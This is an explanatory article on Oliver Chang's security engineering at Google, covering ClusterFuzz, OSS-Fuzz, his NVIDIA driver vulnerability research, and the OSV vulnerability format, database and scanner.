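# Oliver Chang's security engineering at Google: ClusterFuzz, OSS-Fuzz, OSV and fuzzing with language models

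## Oliver Chang's roles at Google and the ClusterFuzz system for testing Chrome

Oliver Chang is a software engineer at Google, based in Sydney, who builds systems for finding and tracking security flaws. He worked on ClusterFuzz, which tests the Chrome browser automatically. He then helped start OSS-Fuzz, which has offered the same kind of testing to open-source projects since December 2016. He also founded OSV, a database and data format for open-source vulnerabilities. From 2023 his team used large language models to write some of the code this testing needs.

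The bylines on Chang's posts give a rough outline of his career. In February 2016 he signed *Racing MIDI messages in Chrome* (Chang, 2016) as a member of the Chrome Security team. It was a guest post for Project Zero, the Google team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. That December he was one of five people who signed Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016), with the title of security engineer on Chrome, and he still had a Chrome security title in 2017. By November 2018 he had moved to the Google Security Team, where *A New Chapter for OSS-Fuzz* (Ruhstaller and Chang, 2018) lists him as a software engineer. In a May 2024 copy of his GitHub profile, he describes himself as a senior staff software engineer working on open source security.

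He seems to have stayed at Google since. His academic profile on Researchr, *Oliver Chang*, still listed Google as his affiliation in July 2026, next to a paper for that year's FSE conference on software engineering. Later that month Google announced automatic patches for OSS-Fuzz in *From Finding to Fixing*, written by Kilian and Ingram (2026) rather than Chang. They did not mention any change in his job, and one announcement is weak evidence of who runs a project.

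### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing means testing a program by running it on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other faults. Arya (2022), in *The Evolution of Fuzzing in Finding the Unknowns*, a talk on the history of fuzzing at Google, used an XML parser as a small example. The test code is a single function of a few lines that receives an array of bytes and passes them to the parser as if they were the contents of an XML file. If the parser builds a document from them, the function frees the memory and returns. A short piece of code like this, which passes a fuzzer's input to the function under test, is called a fuzz target. It runs the parser so that crashes can be detected, but doesn't check whether the XML was parsed correctly.

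The bytes come from a fuzzing engine, a tool that makes small changes to existing inputs. Purely random bytes would achieve very little, because an XML parser rejects almost all of them at the first character. Modern engines therefore measure code coverage, meaning how much of the program the tests have run. Suppose the engine starts from `<a>hi</a>`, and the parser recognises the start of a comment, `<!--`, by checking one character at a time. An input that begins with `<!` gets one check further than any input before it. Because this runs new code, the engine keeps the input and makes further changes to it. After enough rounds, the engine has a valid comment and can start corrupting it. The inputs it keeps are called the corpus.

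Speed matters a great deal in fuzzing because most changes to the inputs uncover nothing. In *Guided in-process fuzzing of Chrome components*, Moroz and Serebryany (2016) explained that libFuzzer, the engine Chrome's developers had adopted, changes the inputs directly in memory and calls the fuzz target again, rather than launching a new process for each test.

Many memory errors in C and C++ programs do not cause a crash. A program that reads two bytes past the end of a buffer will often carry on with whatever it found there. A sanitizer is a check, added by the compiler, that stops the program when it makes such an error. Google published a typical report from AddressSanitizer, the most widely used sanitizer, on the font library FreeType. It showed a two-byte read outside a block of heap memory and gave the function, source file and line. According to Arya, sanitizers slow a program down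 by a factor of only about 1.5, whereas the older checking tool Valgrind was impractical for efficient fuzzing.

Some of the bugs that fuzzing finds are security vulnerabilities. A vulnerability that becomes public may get a CVE, a standard identifier such as CVE-2024-9143. Many crashes never get one because attackers often can't exploit the underlying bug, as when a program runs out of memory or follows a null pointer.

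### From crash to closed bug

When thousands of machines run fuzzers day and night, somebody has to sort the crashes, find out who should fix each one and check the fixes. ClusterFuzz automates that work. Google's *Architecture* page divides the system into a web application, where developers look up crashes and statistics, and a fleet of machines called bots, which take tasks from queues. The tasks include fuzzing, shrinking an input, searching for the change that caused a crash, and testing whether a crash still happens. Cheap cloud machines that may shut down at any moment can do only the fuzzing. Re-testing old crashes has to run without interruption, so it goes to machines that stay up.

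When a sanitizer stops the program, ClusterFuzz has an input and a stack trace, the list of functions that were running at that moment. The same bug may well turn up thousands of times in a day, so ClusterFuzz removes duplicates by turning each trace into a short signature, which Google's *Glossary* calls the crash state, and grouping crashes by it. The sample bug report that Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, shows its developers has three stack frames in this field. The signature is only an approximation, because one bug can crash a program in two places and produce two reports, and two bugs in the same function can look like one.

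ClusterFuzz then minimizes the file that caused the crash, cutting it down to the smallest input that still triggers the same bug. The files that fuzzers produced for Chrome were often several hundred kilobytes long, as Abhishek Arya and Cris Neckar wrote in *Fuzzing for Security* (Chromium Blog, 2012), and most of that had nothing to do with the crash.

It then looks for the code change that introduced the bug by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of revisions that could contain the change. If a program crashes at revision 2,024 but not at revision 1,000, ClusterFuzz runs the input on a build of the middle revision, 1,512. If that build crashes, the bug was introduced at or before 1,512, and otherwise it was introduced later. Ten tests are enough for these 1,024 revisions, and a million revisions would take only about twenty. The result is a regression range, written as two revision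 numbers separated by a colon. The range may contain several commits, since ClusterFuzz can only test revisions for which it has a build.

Bisection depends on the crash being repeatable. If an input crashes a faulty build only one time in five, a run that happens not to crash will send ClusterFuzz into the wrong half of the remaining builds. Later steps will narrow the search within that half without correcting the mistake. This is one reason the system treats unreliable crashes separately.

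ClusterFuzz files a bug when a crash is reliable. The sample report in Chromium's instructions gives the type of error, the memory address, the crash state, a suggested severity, and links to the regression range and the minimized input, which is under seven kilobytes. A developer can download the input to reproduce the crash. In *Episode 9*, a newsletter from Chrome's engineers, Taylor (2019) urged colleagues to trust the severity ratings because they reflect what attackers have done in practice, including taking over a program through a single-byte overflow.

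The bug then stays open until the saved input stops causing a crash. ClusterFuzz runs that input against the latest build once a day, according to Google's *Fixing a bug* guide. When the crash no longer occurs, the system records the range of commits that contains the fix, comments on the bug and changes its status, without anyone having to confirm the result. The test shows only that this one input no longer crashes the program. A change that blocks the symptom but leaves the cause in place will also pass, at least until the fuzzer finds another input that triggers the bug.

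ClusterFuzz has a weaker check for crashes it can't reproduce reliably. It normally gives them low priority, but it files a bug if the same crash state appears very often, even if no single input reproduces it. Google advises developers to wait a few days for a better input and, if none appears, to guess at a fix from the stack trace and see whether the crashes stop. ClusterFuzz closes the bug after two weeks without a crash. That is decent evidence of a fix, but the fuzzer may instead have stopped reaching that part of the code.

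### The growth of ClusterFuzz and its release in 2019

In April 2012 ClusterFuzz ran about 6,000 copies of Chrome at once on several hundred virtual machines and processed about 50 million test cases a day. The Chromium Blog post reported that it had found 95 separate vulnerabilities since going fully online at the end of 2011. Chrome's engineers fixed 44 of them before they reached a stable release. This is probably the best argument for running such a system continuously, because ordinary users were never exposed to those flaws.

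ClusterFuzz had grown much larger by 7 February 2019, when Arya, Chang and colleagues made its code public. *Open sourcing ClusterFuzz* (Arya, Chang and colleagues, 2019) reported that the system ran on over 25,000 cores and had found more than 16,000 bugs in Chrome, plus more than 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects through OSS-Fuzz. It often detected bugs within hours of their introduction and verified the fixes within a day. The 2012 figure of 95 is not directly comparable because it counted only vulnerabilities, while the 2019 totals include all kinds of bugs. The project's code page gives a more recent figure of about 27,000 bugs found at Google as of February 2023.

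Even after Google published the code, ClusterFuzz was not easy to run elsewhere. A full installation relied on half a dozen Google Cloud services for storage, queues and logs, although the fuzzing machines could be anywhere. Developers could try a reduced version on their own Linux or Mac computers. At first, ClusterFuzz supported only Monorail, the bug tracker that Chromium used, as Google noted in the documentation. Support for Jira, which many companies use, came later.

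### Who built what

Arya, Chang, Max Moroz, Martin Barbella and Jonathan Metzman wrote that "we" had developed ClusterFuzz over eight years, which puts the start in 2011, but they cannot all have worked on it throughout. The 2012 post, which does not carry Chang's name, already describes every main step of the pipeline, from analyzing crashes to verifying fixes. A conference biography, InfoconDB's *Abhishek Arya*, calls Arya the founder of ClusterFuzz, which fits the dates.

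Sources differ slightly on when Google built ClusterFuzz. Chromium's *Security Bugs* page gives 2009. Arya dated the ClusterFuzz pipeline to 2011 and 2012, and an earlier prototype, which ran on spare capacity in Google's data centres, to 2009 and 2010. The Chromium date may refer to the prototype. Both dates are earlier than any public record of Chang's work on the system.

That work appears in Chromium's code reviews from the end of 2015. On 14 December, Chang submitted *Roll PDFium ebc7695..1407c97* (2015), a routine one-line change that brought a newer version of Chrome's PDF library into the browser. Early in 2016, he added the library's first libFuzzer fuzz targets in *Add initial libfuzzers for fm2js transpiling and XML parsing*.

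In a more useful change that spring, Chang (2016), in *Pull in libFuzzer as a third party dep*, made libFuzzer part of the normal Chromium download, at first only for Linux. Until then, Chromium developers had to build the Clang compiler on their own machines before they could use it. Chang had proposed copying the files in, but a reviewer suggested linking to a mirror of the engine's code so that an update would mean changing a single number, and Chang arranged for the mirror. A fuzzing system can only test code for which somebody has written a fuzz target, and people write more targets when the tools are easy to get. Chrome Security reported in its summary of the first quarter of 2016 that Chromium had reached 70 libFuzzer targets, with the help of many developers in several teams.

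By late 2016 Chang was one of three owners of the ClusterFuzz directory in Chromium's source code, together with Arya and Moroz. Owners in Chromium can approve changes to their part of the code. So he joined a system that had been running for about four years and became one of the people responsible for it within about a year of his first visible changes. It is unclear exactly when he started working on ClusterFuzz.

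Credit for OSS-Fuzz is harder to divide because the biographies differ. One conference biography of Chang says he started both OSS-Fuzz and OSV, while his GitHub profile calls him the founder of OSV and a co-founder of OSS-Fuzz. A 2024 biography of Arya on the conference site Sched credits Arya with building OSS-Fuzz and with the leadership that led to OSV's data format. "Co-founder" is the preferable description of Chang's role in OSS-Fuzz because it is his own, is a more limited claim than the alternative, and is consistent with the five signatures on the 2016 announcement.

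### The NVIDIA driver research

Chang also looked for vulnerabilities by reading code. He found the bug described in his February 2016 post this way, during an organised hunt for flaws in how Chrome's processes send messages to each other. Chrome Security later cited that post when it explained that the team paid for code audits as well as fuzzing because fuzzing does not find every bug.

Later in 2016 he took this further in a side project with Project Zero on NVIDIA's graphics drivers for Windows. Google customarily let engineers spend a fifth of their time on such work outside their main job. The drivers accept requests from ordinary programs and run inside the operating system's kernel, where a mistake can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Chang reported 16 vulnerabilities. Thirteen were in the code behind about 400 NVIDIA-specific commands, and most of those were very basic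 mistakes, such as missing checks on the size of the data.

He found most of the bugs by manually analyzing the compiled drivers, helped by scripts he wrote for the disassembler IDA. He also wrote a fuzzer, which he called "surprisingly successful given how simple it was". Chang did not break the 16 bugs down by method, so it is unclear how many the fuzzer would have found without him. It probably succeeded partly because the drivers contained simple mistakes, which a simple fuzzer can find. He checked whether an attacker could reach any of the bugs remotely, for instance through graphics on a web page, and it appeared that an attacker could not.

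Chang reported the first bug on 26 July 2016, and NVIDIA fixed most of the bugs well before Project Zero's deadline. Its 21 September release fixed six, but the release notes mentioned only "security updates", and the company planned to publish the details a month later. Chang and Project Zero objected to this patch gap because an attacker can compare the old and new drivers to find a flaw, then use it against people who have not been told the update is urgent and have not yet installed it.

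A second release on 23 October fixed the other eight bugs that NVIDIA knew of by then, and a public bulletin followed five days later. On 4 November Chang realised that one of the fixes did not work properly and told the company. The first six fixes had gone more than 30 days without public details. Chang wrote that NVIDIA seemed to be trying to shorten the gap after that, but its later bulletins were inconsistent.

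## How OSS-Fuzz tests open-source software, and what it misses

On 1 December 2016, Google announced OSS-Fuzz as a free service for open-source projects. Chang signed the announcement with four colleagues: Mike Aizatsky and Kostya Serebryany, software engineers on the Dynamic Tools team; Abhishek Arya, another Chrome security engineer; and Meredith Whittaker, Google's open research lead. They had developed the service with the Core Infrastructure Initiative, an industry programme that supported widely used open-source software.

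Google launched OSS-Fuzz in response to Heartbleed, as it later explained in *Fuzzing beyond memory corruption* (2022). Heartbleed was a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. A fuzzer could have found the fairly simple memory error that caused it, but few open-source developers used fuzzing at the time because it took so much manual work. Chrome's engineers had already automated most of that work in ClusterFuzz, and little of that work is specific to browsers. Google also stood to benefit, since its products and internal systems rely on open-source software.

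### From a maintainer's files to a public bug report

A project qualifies for OSS-Fuzz if it has many users or is critical to the world's IT infrastructure, a rule that the founders deliberately left open to interpretation. According to Google's *Accepting New Projects*, a maintainer applies by submitting a short configuration file with the project's homepage, code repository and main language, plus the email address of an established developer who will receive the bug reports. The tutorial *Integrating fuzzing into your open source project with OSS-Fuzz* lists the configuration file as required, along with a Dockerfile that sets up the build environment and a script that compiles the code.

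Writing the fuzz targets takes more thought, because the writer, whether a maintainer or an outside volunteer, has to choose which functions to test and call them as a real program would. In *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz*, Google also recommends a set of good sample inputs to start from and, for some formats, a dictionary of words from the input language, such as XML tags.

After that the process is automatic. OSS-Fuzz regularly rebuilds the project from its current source code, and ClusterFuzz downloads the fuzz targets and runs them. When ClusterFuzz finds a bug, it files a private report and copies in the project's contacts. Google publishes the report once ClusterFuzz has verified a fix or after 90 days, whichever comes first. Google's *Bug disclosure guidelines* allow a grace period if the developers have scheduled a patch for release within 14 days of the deadline. The deadline pushes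 maintainers to release fixes quickly, but if a volunteer can't finish in time, the report becomes public while the flaw is still in the software.

FreeType displays text on more than a billion devices, and its security matters because web pages can load their own fonts. Werner Lemberg, one of its developers, was an early user of OSS-Fuzz. The fuzzer found the two-byte read in FreeType only a few hours after the source code change that introduced it. OSS-Fuzz notified the maintainer, who fixed the bug, and the system then confirmed the fix, all in a single day. This is a favourable example because a fuzz target already reached the faulty code, the change was recent and the maintainer responded at once.

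### Rewards for the work that fuzzing creates

By May 2017 OSS-Fuzz was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day, compared with about 4 trillion a week at launch. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that it had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities. Of these, 33 were in LibreOffice and 25 in PCRE2, a text-matching library. The service had also reported more than 300 cases in which a program ran out of time or memory. Some projects don't treat these as bugs, but fixing them lets the fuzzer get further.

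All of this made work for developers, many of whom maintained their projects in their spare time. Chang and colleagues therefore offered $1,000 to eligible projects that joined and up to $20,000 for "ideal integration", which had four parts worth up to $5,000 each:

- keeping the fuzz targets in the project's own repository and building them with sanitizers
- writing efficient fuzz targets that cover more than 80% of the code
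- maintaining the targets and running them in the project's regular tests
- a bonus, at Google's discretion, for exceptional work

These terms paid for good fuzz targets and their upkeep, and offered nothing for each bug fixed.

In November 2018 Ruhstaller and Chang announced that Google had merged several internal bug-finding tools into the same workflow. Until then, its security team had reported and followed up on those tools' findings by hand in each project's bug tracker. They also offered some projects a sample fuzz target to get them started. New software generated many of these samples by detecting how programs normally use a library, so Google was already trying to automate the writing of fuzz targets.

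### Beyond memory errors

AddressSanitizer can't detect a flaw that never misuses memory. In December 2021 such a flaw, Log4Shell, let attackers take over servers through Log4j, a Java logging library. In response, Google worked with the security company Code Intelligence to fuzz Log4j and detect this kind of attack, as it described in *Improving OSS-Fuzz and Jazzer to catch Log4Shell* (2021).

It also built SystemSan, a sanitizer that detects inputs that can make a program run arbitrary commands. SystemSan uses ptrace, a Linux interface for observing another process, and works with any programming language. In 2022 it found a serious vulnerability in TinyGLTF, a library that loads 3D models. A model file can contain the name of an image, and TinyGLTF passed that name to a function that expands file paths but also runs any command between backticks. A malicious model could therefore run commands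 on the computer that loaded it. Vumetric's *Google urges open source community to fuzz test code* (2022) attributes the post about this work to Jonathan Metzman and Dongge Liu, so Chang's part in it is unclear.

### Growth since 2016

Google raised the maximum reward per project to $30,000. It announced the increase in *Taking the next step* (2023), which Vumetric's *Google boosts bounties for open source flaws found via fuzzing* (2023) attributes to Chang. By then Google had paid over $600,000 to more than 65 contributors, an average of roughly $9,000 each. The post gives the number of vulnerabilities as over 8,800, compared with 8,900 that month on the project's main page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*.

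| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | several | 150 | not given | Google |
| May 2017 | 47 | over 1,000 | 264 potential | Chang and colleagues |
| November 2018 | not given | over 9,000 | not given | Ruhstaller and Chang |
| December 2021 | over 500 | not given | over 7,000 | Google |
| September 2022 | 700 | over 26,000 | over 8,000 | Google |
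| February 2023 | 850 | 28,000 | over 8,900 | Google |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | over 50,000 | over 13,000 | Google's *OSS-Fuzz* |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the early figures count bugs found or reported, while those from September 2022 on count bugs that OSS-Fuzz helped get fixed. Google had not updated the May 2025 totals on the project page by September 2026. In July 2026 Kilian and Ingram gave only a rough figure, "tens of thousands of bugs". The figure of 1,000 projects is probably rounded down, since Shirai, Nourry and colleagues counted 1,288 that had used the service by January 2025 (*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, 2025).

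Most of the vulnerabilities OSS-Fuzz has found probably never received a CVE. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and found that developers often fixed them quickly but people rarely filed CVEs for the security flaws.

More than 1,000 people have contributed to the OSS-Fuzz code. Ecosyste.ms' *pysecsan*, an index page for the project, lists 744 of nearly 12,000 commits, about 6%, under Chang's name. David Korczynski of the security firm Ada Logics made twice as many. Commit counts are a crude measure of a contributor's importance, but they show that other people did much of the work.

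### Why years of fuzzing leave bugs behind

OSS-Fuzz finds bugs most often when a project first joins. Shirai and colleagues studied 878 projects and found that 36% had a bug in their first fuzzing session and 20% in their second. By the 26th session the share was below 5%, and it then settled at around 2%. At one session a day, a typical project would still have a new bug in about eight sessions a year. The decline may mean that few bugs are left, or that the fuzzer has stopped reaching the code that contains them.

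Chang co-authored *Beyond the Coverage Plateau* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2023), a study of the second possibility. It started from the observation that fuzzers in benchmark tests often stop reaching new code after about 12 hours. The study used Fuzz Introspector, a tool Chang had also worked on, to list the conditions in a program where a fuzzer gets stuck, which the paper calls fuzz blockers. Chang, Emamdoost and colleagues reported using the same tool to fix a gap in the testing of the PDF reader xpdf.

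Wentao Gao, the lead author, spent three months part-time tracing the causes of 34 blockers in two libraries, libpng for images and iGraph for network analysis. In 21 of them (61.7%), the blocking condition did not depend on the fuzzer's input, so running the same fuzz target for longer would never get past it.

One of the libpng blockers involved types of data that the library doesn't recognise. A PNG file can contain such data, but libpng handles it only if the calling program has first switched that feature on. The project's single fuzz target never did, so more than six years of fuzzing had never run the code for it. The fuzzer reached that code when the researchers wrote a new fuzz target that used a simpler set of libpng functions. In iGraph, one fuzz target always supplied a directed graph, so the functions for undirected graphs never ran.

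The 61.7% figure comes from a small and uneven sample. All 12 blockers in libpng were independent of the input, compared with 9 of 22 in iGraph, and two of those nine block code that no fuzz target can ever run. Work on OpenSSL had also started, but these results leave it out, partly because Fuzz Introspector had made errors there.

*Not In My Git Yard* (2026), a study of whether fuzzing can catch backdoors hidden in open-source code, provides stronger evidence. It measured how much of the affected code the fuzzers could reach for 337 commits in 12 projects. The average was about 32%, which the study attributes mainly to the fuzz targets available at the time. With the projects' modern fuzz targets, coverage of the same commits was typically almost complete. Because the code under test was the same, this is good evidence that the older fuzz targets were the problem.

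OSS-Fuzz had tested GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux desktops, for seven years when a researcher at GitHub Security Lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024, several of them high-risk. The likely reason, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, is that the project had two active fuzz targets, which covered around 19% of its code. The compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage. GitHub also counted 139 fuzz targets for OpenSSL, although Gao and colleagues had counted 13 in early 2023. OSS-Fuzz tests several versions of OpenSSL, so the larger number may include the same target more than once.

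The researcher also blamed a false sense of security. Developers who aren't security experts may enrol a project, assume that Google is protecting it and forget about it, even if the build has failed and no fuzzing is taking place. Something similar happened to curl, the widely used download tool. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) found that curl's fuzzing was ineffective for about a year from the end of 2022 because OpenSSL, which it depends on, no longer compiled. Some of curl's fuzz targets still worked, so the build as a whole did not fail.

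Such cases are not typical. Across the 342 projects that Görz and colleagues studied, average coverage fell only slightly when nobody updated the fuzz targets, and the rate of bug discovery stayed fairly steady. About 5% of fuzz targets lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. These averages leave out targets that had stopped building, and 18% of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds.

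Better fuzz targets would not catch everything. A line of code may run thousands of times without receiving the one value that makes it divide by zero. One bug in the XML library libxml2 needs an input larger than two gigabytes, far more than fuzzers normally try. Fuzzers also miss bugs in code that Google tests intensively. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares a fuzzer with a system based on a language model, both of which Google runs regularly on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months the fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and the language-model system found 45, with an overlap of about 25%. In separate experiments the overlap was nearer 60%, which still leaves many vulnerabilities that only one of the tools could find.

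A shortage of good fuzz targets was the main constraint on OSS-Fuzz, and Google could not fix it by adding machines. The OSS-Fuzz *FAQ* tells maintainers that they need more fuzz targets once a fuzzer has covered all the code it can reach. Writing each target takes knowledge of a particular library, and with over 1,000 projects there were never enough people with both the knowledge and the time.

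Google's financial rewards had a limited effect. In 2017 Google made part of its largest reward conditional on coverage above 80%, and it later offered money for passing 50%, but Görz and colleagues found relatively little data from projects above 50%. They also found a burst of new bugs in the days after developers updated their fuzz targets, so the updates were worth making. By 2023 some programs could write fuzz targets automatically, but Gao and colleagues noted that FUDGE was closed-source and FuzzGen supported only certain kinds of libraries. FUDGE also needed existing code that used a library's functions, and the researchers knew of no such code in libpng for the simpler functions that had got them past the blocker.

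## How OSV records which versions a vulnerability affects

When a maintainer fixes a bug that OSS-Fuzz has found, programs that include an older copy of the library remain vulnerable until their own developers update it. Those developers first have to know whether their version contains the bug. Even when the bug had a CVE entry, software often could not use the entry to check whether a given version was affected. Standards such as Common Platform Enumeration, a naming scheme for software of all kinds, describe versions in ways that often do not match the release tags and commit hashes of open-source projects.

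On 5 February 2021, Chang and Kim Lewandowski, both then in the Google Security Team, announced Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) in Google's *Launching OSV*. The database records the points at which each vulnerability entered and left a project's code. It opened with thousands of vulnerabilities from more than 380 projects in OSS-Fuzz.

Fuzzing data suited this purpose because each bug came with an input that reproduced it. With that input and instructions for building the project, OSV could bisect the commit history to find the commits that introduced and fixed the bug. It then identified which releases contained the bug, allowing for fixes that maintainers had copied to older branches.

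One early record, OSV-2020-584, covers a three-byte write outside a block of heap memory in ICU, a library that handles Unicode text. Its description gives little more than the type of crash and the name of a source file. But the record also has the hashes of the two commits, so a program can check whether a particular copy of ICU is affected. A developer could send OSV a commit hash or version number and get back a list of matching vulnerabilities.

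### A format for other databases

Other open-source communities already had vulnerability databases, but each used its own format, so a tool that checked several needed separate code for each. In June 2021 Google published a shared format, the OSV schema. Chang wrote the original version with Russ Cox, also of Google. Google (2021) credited its open source security team, its Go programming language team and outside developers, who had sent hundreds of comments on a draft. They had found no existing standard that used each ecosystem's own package names and version numbers and could be processed without code specific to each ecosystem. An ecosystem is a collection of packages with common rules, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python or a Linux distribution.

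The first databases to export the format were those for Go, Rust, Python and OSS-Fuzz, and DWF, which included the Linux kernel. Chang told VentureBeat that feedback from the databases' maintainers helped "improve, and generalize the format", and that the maintainers later changed some of their existing data to fit it. Each community kept its own database, and OSV copied the records into one place.

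The schema soon became a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, while Google continued to run the database. *Getting to know the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format* (Chang and Catlin, 2023) reported that the format covered 18 ecosystems and 44,000 advisories by May 2023. Kate Catlin worked on GitHub's advisory database, which opened its records to public corrections in 2022 and received more than 1,800 proposed edits.

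### What a record contains

GitHub's record for a flaw in elliptic, a JavaScript cryptography library, shows the main fields of the OSV schema. Versions before 6.5.4 did not check that a public key was valid, which could expose the private key after repeated key exchanges.

The record's identifier is GHSA-r9p9-mrjm-926w, where the prefix stands for GitHub's database. Its aliases field contains CVE-2020-28498, the same vulnerability's CVE number. *Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2026) defines two records as aliases only if they affect any given piece of software in the same way and the same patch fixes both. A Linux distribution's advisory about its own copy of a library does not qualify, because the distribution may have fixed the flaw in a different version. Such an advisory lists the original vulnerability in a separate field, "upstream".

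The package field has two required parts, the ecosystem (such as npm) and the name (such as elliptic). The name alone would be ambiguous, because npm and PyPI have unrelated packages called zlib.

A record can list vulnerable versions individually, describe them as ranges, or do both. A range consists of events, each with a single version. The elliptic record has two events, which mark the flaw as introduced in "0", meaning the first version, and fixed in 6.5.4.

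### How a program checks a version

A version is vulnerable if it appears in the version list or falls inside any of the ranges. To check a range, a program sorts the events from oldest to newest and starts with the version marked safe. It then goes through each event at or before that version, changing the mark to vulnerable for an "introduced" event and back to safe for a "fixed" event. The mark after the last of these events is the result. A range therefore includes the version that introduced the bug but excludes the one that fixed it.

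In an invented example, a bug enters a package in version 1.1 and the maintainers fix it in 1.3. They accidentally bring it back in 2.0.0 and fix it again in 2.0.1.

| Version checked | Introduced in 1.1 | Fixed in 1.3 | Introduced in 2.0.0 | Fixed in 2.0.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | vulnerable | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply | vulnerable |
| 1.3 | vulnerable | safe | does not apply | does not apply | safe |
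| 2.0.0 | vulnerable | safe | vulnerable | does not apply | vulnerable |

A record that simply covered all versions before 2.0.1 would have wrongly flagged 1.3.

The rule depends on sorting versions correctly, which is difficult. Alphabetical order would put 1.10 before 1.9, and a Debian version can look like `1.2.1-2.2+wheezy3`, so each range has a type. One type is for packages that strictly follow semantic versioning, a public standard with fixed ordering rules. Another is for ecosystems with their own rules, and for these the schema recommends a full version list as well, so that a program can look for an exact match. Outside tools have taken time to support both. Cloudsmith, a company that hosts software packages, already matched semantic versions against OSV when it announced support for Debian, Alpine, PyPI and others in *Vulnerability detection now covers ecosystem-native OSV advisories*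 in June 2026.

The third type is for Git commits. Because Git history can branch, one commit counts as earlier than another only if it is the other's ancestor. Suppose a maintainer fixes a bug on the main branch and copies the fix to an older release branch. The copy is a new commit with its own hash, and the original fix is not an ancestor of any commit on the release branch. Unless the record lists both fixes, a program using it will still flag the repaired branch as vulnerable.

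### C, C++ and the scanner

C and C++ have no central package registry. Projects often link to a particular commit of a library's repository or copy its files into their own, so there may be no package version to look up. Until late 2023, OSV had commit-level data only for C and C++ vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found.

In November 2023 Chang and his colleague Andrew Pollock announced on the OSV blog that the team had added commit ranges to more than 30,000 advisories from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government database that adds details to CVEs. An algorithm matched the patch information in each entry to the release tags in the project's repository. This greatly widened coverage, but the new ranges are probably less reliable than those from OSS-Fuzz, because nobody had run a test to confirm which commits introduced and fixed each bug.

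OSV-Scanner, the team's own tool, uses this data to check a whole project. It reads the project's lockfile, which lists exact package versions, and reports known vulnerabilities in those versions. For linked C and C++ libraries, it looks up the commit. If a project has copied a library's files, the scanner uses an experimental OSV service to estimate the library's version. The scanner found vulnerabilities in at least six libraries copied into OpenCV, a computer vision library. One vulnerability, in openjpeg, had an identifier beginning with "OSV", a prefix that OSV uses only for OSS-Fuzz findings.

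A project that includes a vulnerable version of a package does not necessarily put its users at risk, because it may never run the faulty code. By late 2023 OSV-Scanner could analyze which functions call which others in Go and Rust programs. Some records name the vulnerable function, as the Rust database does for a flaw in the http package, so the scanner can check whether the program calls it. The OSV team later added suggested upgrades and checks on the indirect dependencies of Java projects. The scanner can also check container images, which companies often use to ship server software.

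### Chang's account of the design

Chang explained the choices behind the schema in "Lessons from OSV", a talk at VulnCon 2025, a conference on vulnerability management. According to Conference Intel's summary, the aim was a minimal, consistent and machine-readable format, so that developers could automate work that had been complex and error-prone.

The specification defines only the fields that databases have to share and leaves everything else to custom fields, whose meaning each database or ecosystem decides. New minor versions may add fields but can't change the meaning of old ones, so an older program can ignore fields it doesn't recognise. These rules make the format easier to adopt, but they also limit what a general tool can do with a record. In the specification's own examples, GitHub and the Rust database put their severity ratings ("MODERATE" and "HIGH") in different custom fields.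 The shared field for standard severity scores is optional, and the Rust example doesn't use it.

Chang also discussed VEX as future work. In a VEX document, a software producer states whether a known vulnerability affects its product. Like the scanner's analysis of function calls, this would help identify products that contain a vulnerable version but are still safe. In March 2023, Chang, Brandon Lum and Meder Kydyraliev had already written on the OSV blog that producing these statements was still largely manual and expensive.

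### OSV in 2026

In November 2026 OSV's *Vulnerability Database* listed 2,642,475 records, up from about 635,000 in early May. Most of the increase is a poor measure of how many flaws people had found. Records from Chainguard, a company that supplies container images, rose from 5,876 to 1,304,794, and those for its Linux distribution, Wolfi, rose from 3,745 to 332,025. These two increases made up about four-fifths of the growth.

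The likely cause is a change in how Chainguard publishes its advisories. Chainguard's *SecDB is the past, OSV is the future* describes a new version of its OSV feed that is more granular and includes vulnerabilities without a fix. By late October, 7,442 Chainguard records were linked to a single flaw in Go's build tools (OSV's *CVE-2026-27140*, 2026). The overall total is also the sum of the figures for each ecosystem, so a record that covers two ecosystems may be counted twice.

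The range of sources is a better sign of adoption. The database had 44 categories in November 2026, and the January 2026 specification lists more than 40 databases with their own identifiers, including those of GitHub, Red Hat, Ubuntu and curl. According to OpenSSF's *OSV Schema*, OSV's team converts some other data itself, including Debian's and the NVD's. Another source is a collection of malicious packages, so some records concern deliberate attacks rather than mistakes.

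OSS-Fuzz initially supplied all of OSV's data but now accounts for 4,060 records, or about one in 650. OSS-Fuzz's own count is over 13,000, and the reason for the gap is unclear.

### Errors and missing records

As more databases joined, OSV inherited their mistakes. Lorentz (2025), in *Mapping known vulnerabilities to SWH*, compared OSV's records with Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. He classed about 7,000 of roughly 100,000 distinct package entries as bogus. He also found that the "introduced" event was often "0", as in the elliptic record, so programs treat every version before the fix as vulnerable. Users of a version that predates the bug then get a false warning. OSS-Fuzz could be more accurate because it had an input for testing old versions, but most advisories written by people probably don't include one.

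Lorentz also complained about where the ranges end. Many records leave out copies of a fix on other branches, which causes the false alarms described above. Others use "last_affected", which marks the last version known to be vulnerable. Programs then treat all later versions as safe, even if nobody has fixed the bug. The "limit" event, which confines a range to certain branches, can exclude vulnerable commits on other branches. Lorentz called both events "lies". Chang and Cox warn about the same risks in the specification and strongly recommend using "fixed" wherever possible, so the weakness is partly in how databases use the format.

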